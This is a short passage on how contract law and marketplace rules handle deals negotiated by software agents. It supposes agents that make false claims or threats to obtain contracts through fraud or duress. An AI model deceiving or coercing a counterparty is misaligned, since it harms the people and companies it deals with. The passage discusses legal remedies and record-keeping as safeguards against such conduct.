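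Ordinary law gives some further protection. Many legal systems let a company escape a contract it made because of fraud or duress, and the company can still do so if software negotiated the contract. But it has to discover what happened and prove it, perhaps from thousands of messages that no person has read. A marketplace for agents can act sooner if its terms forbid false claims and threats between agents and require members to keep records of what their agents knew. These terms bind only members, so they do not cover an agent that approaches the buyer from outside the marketplace.
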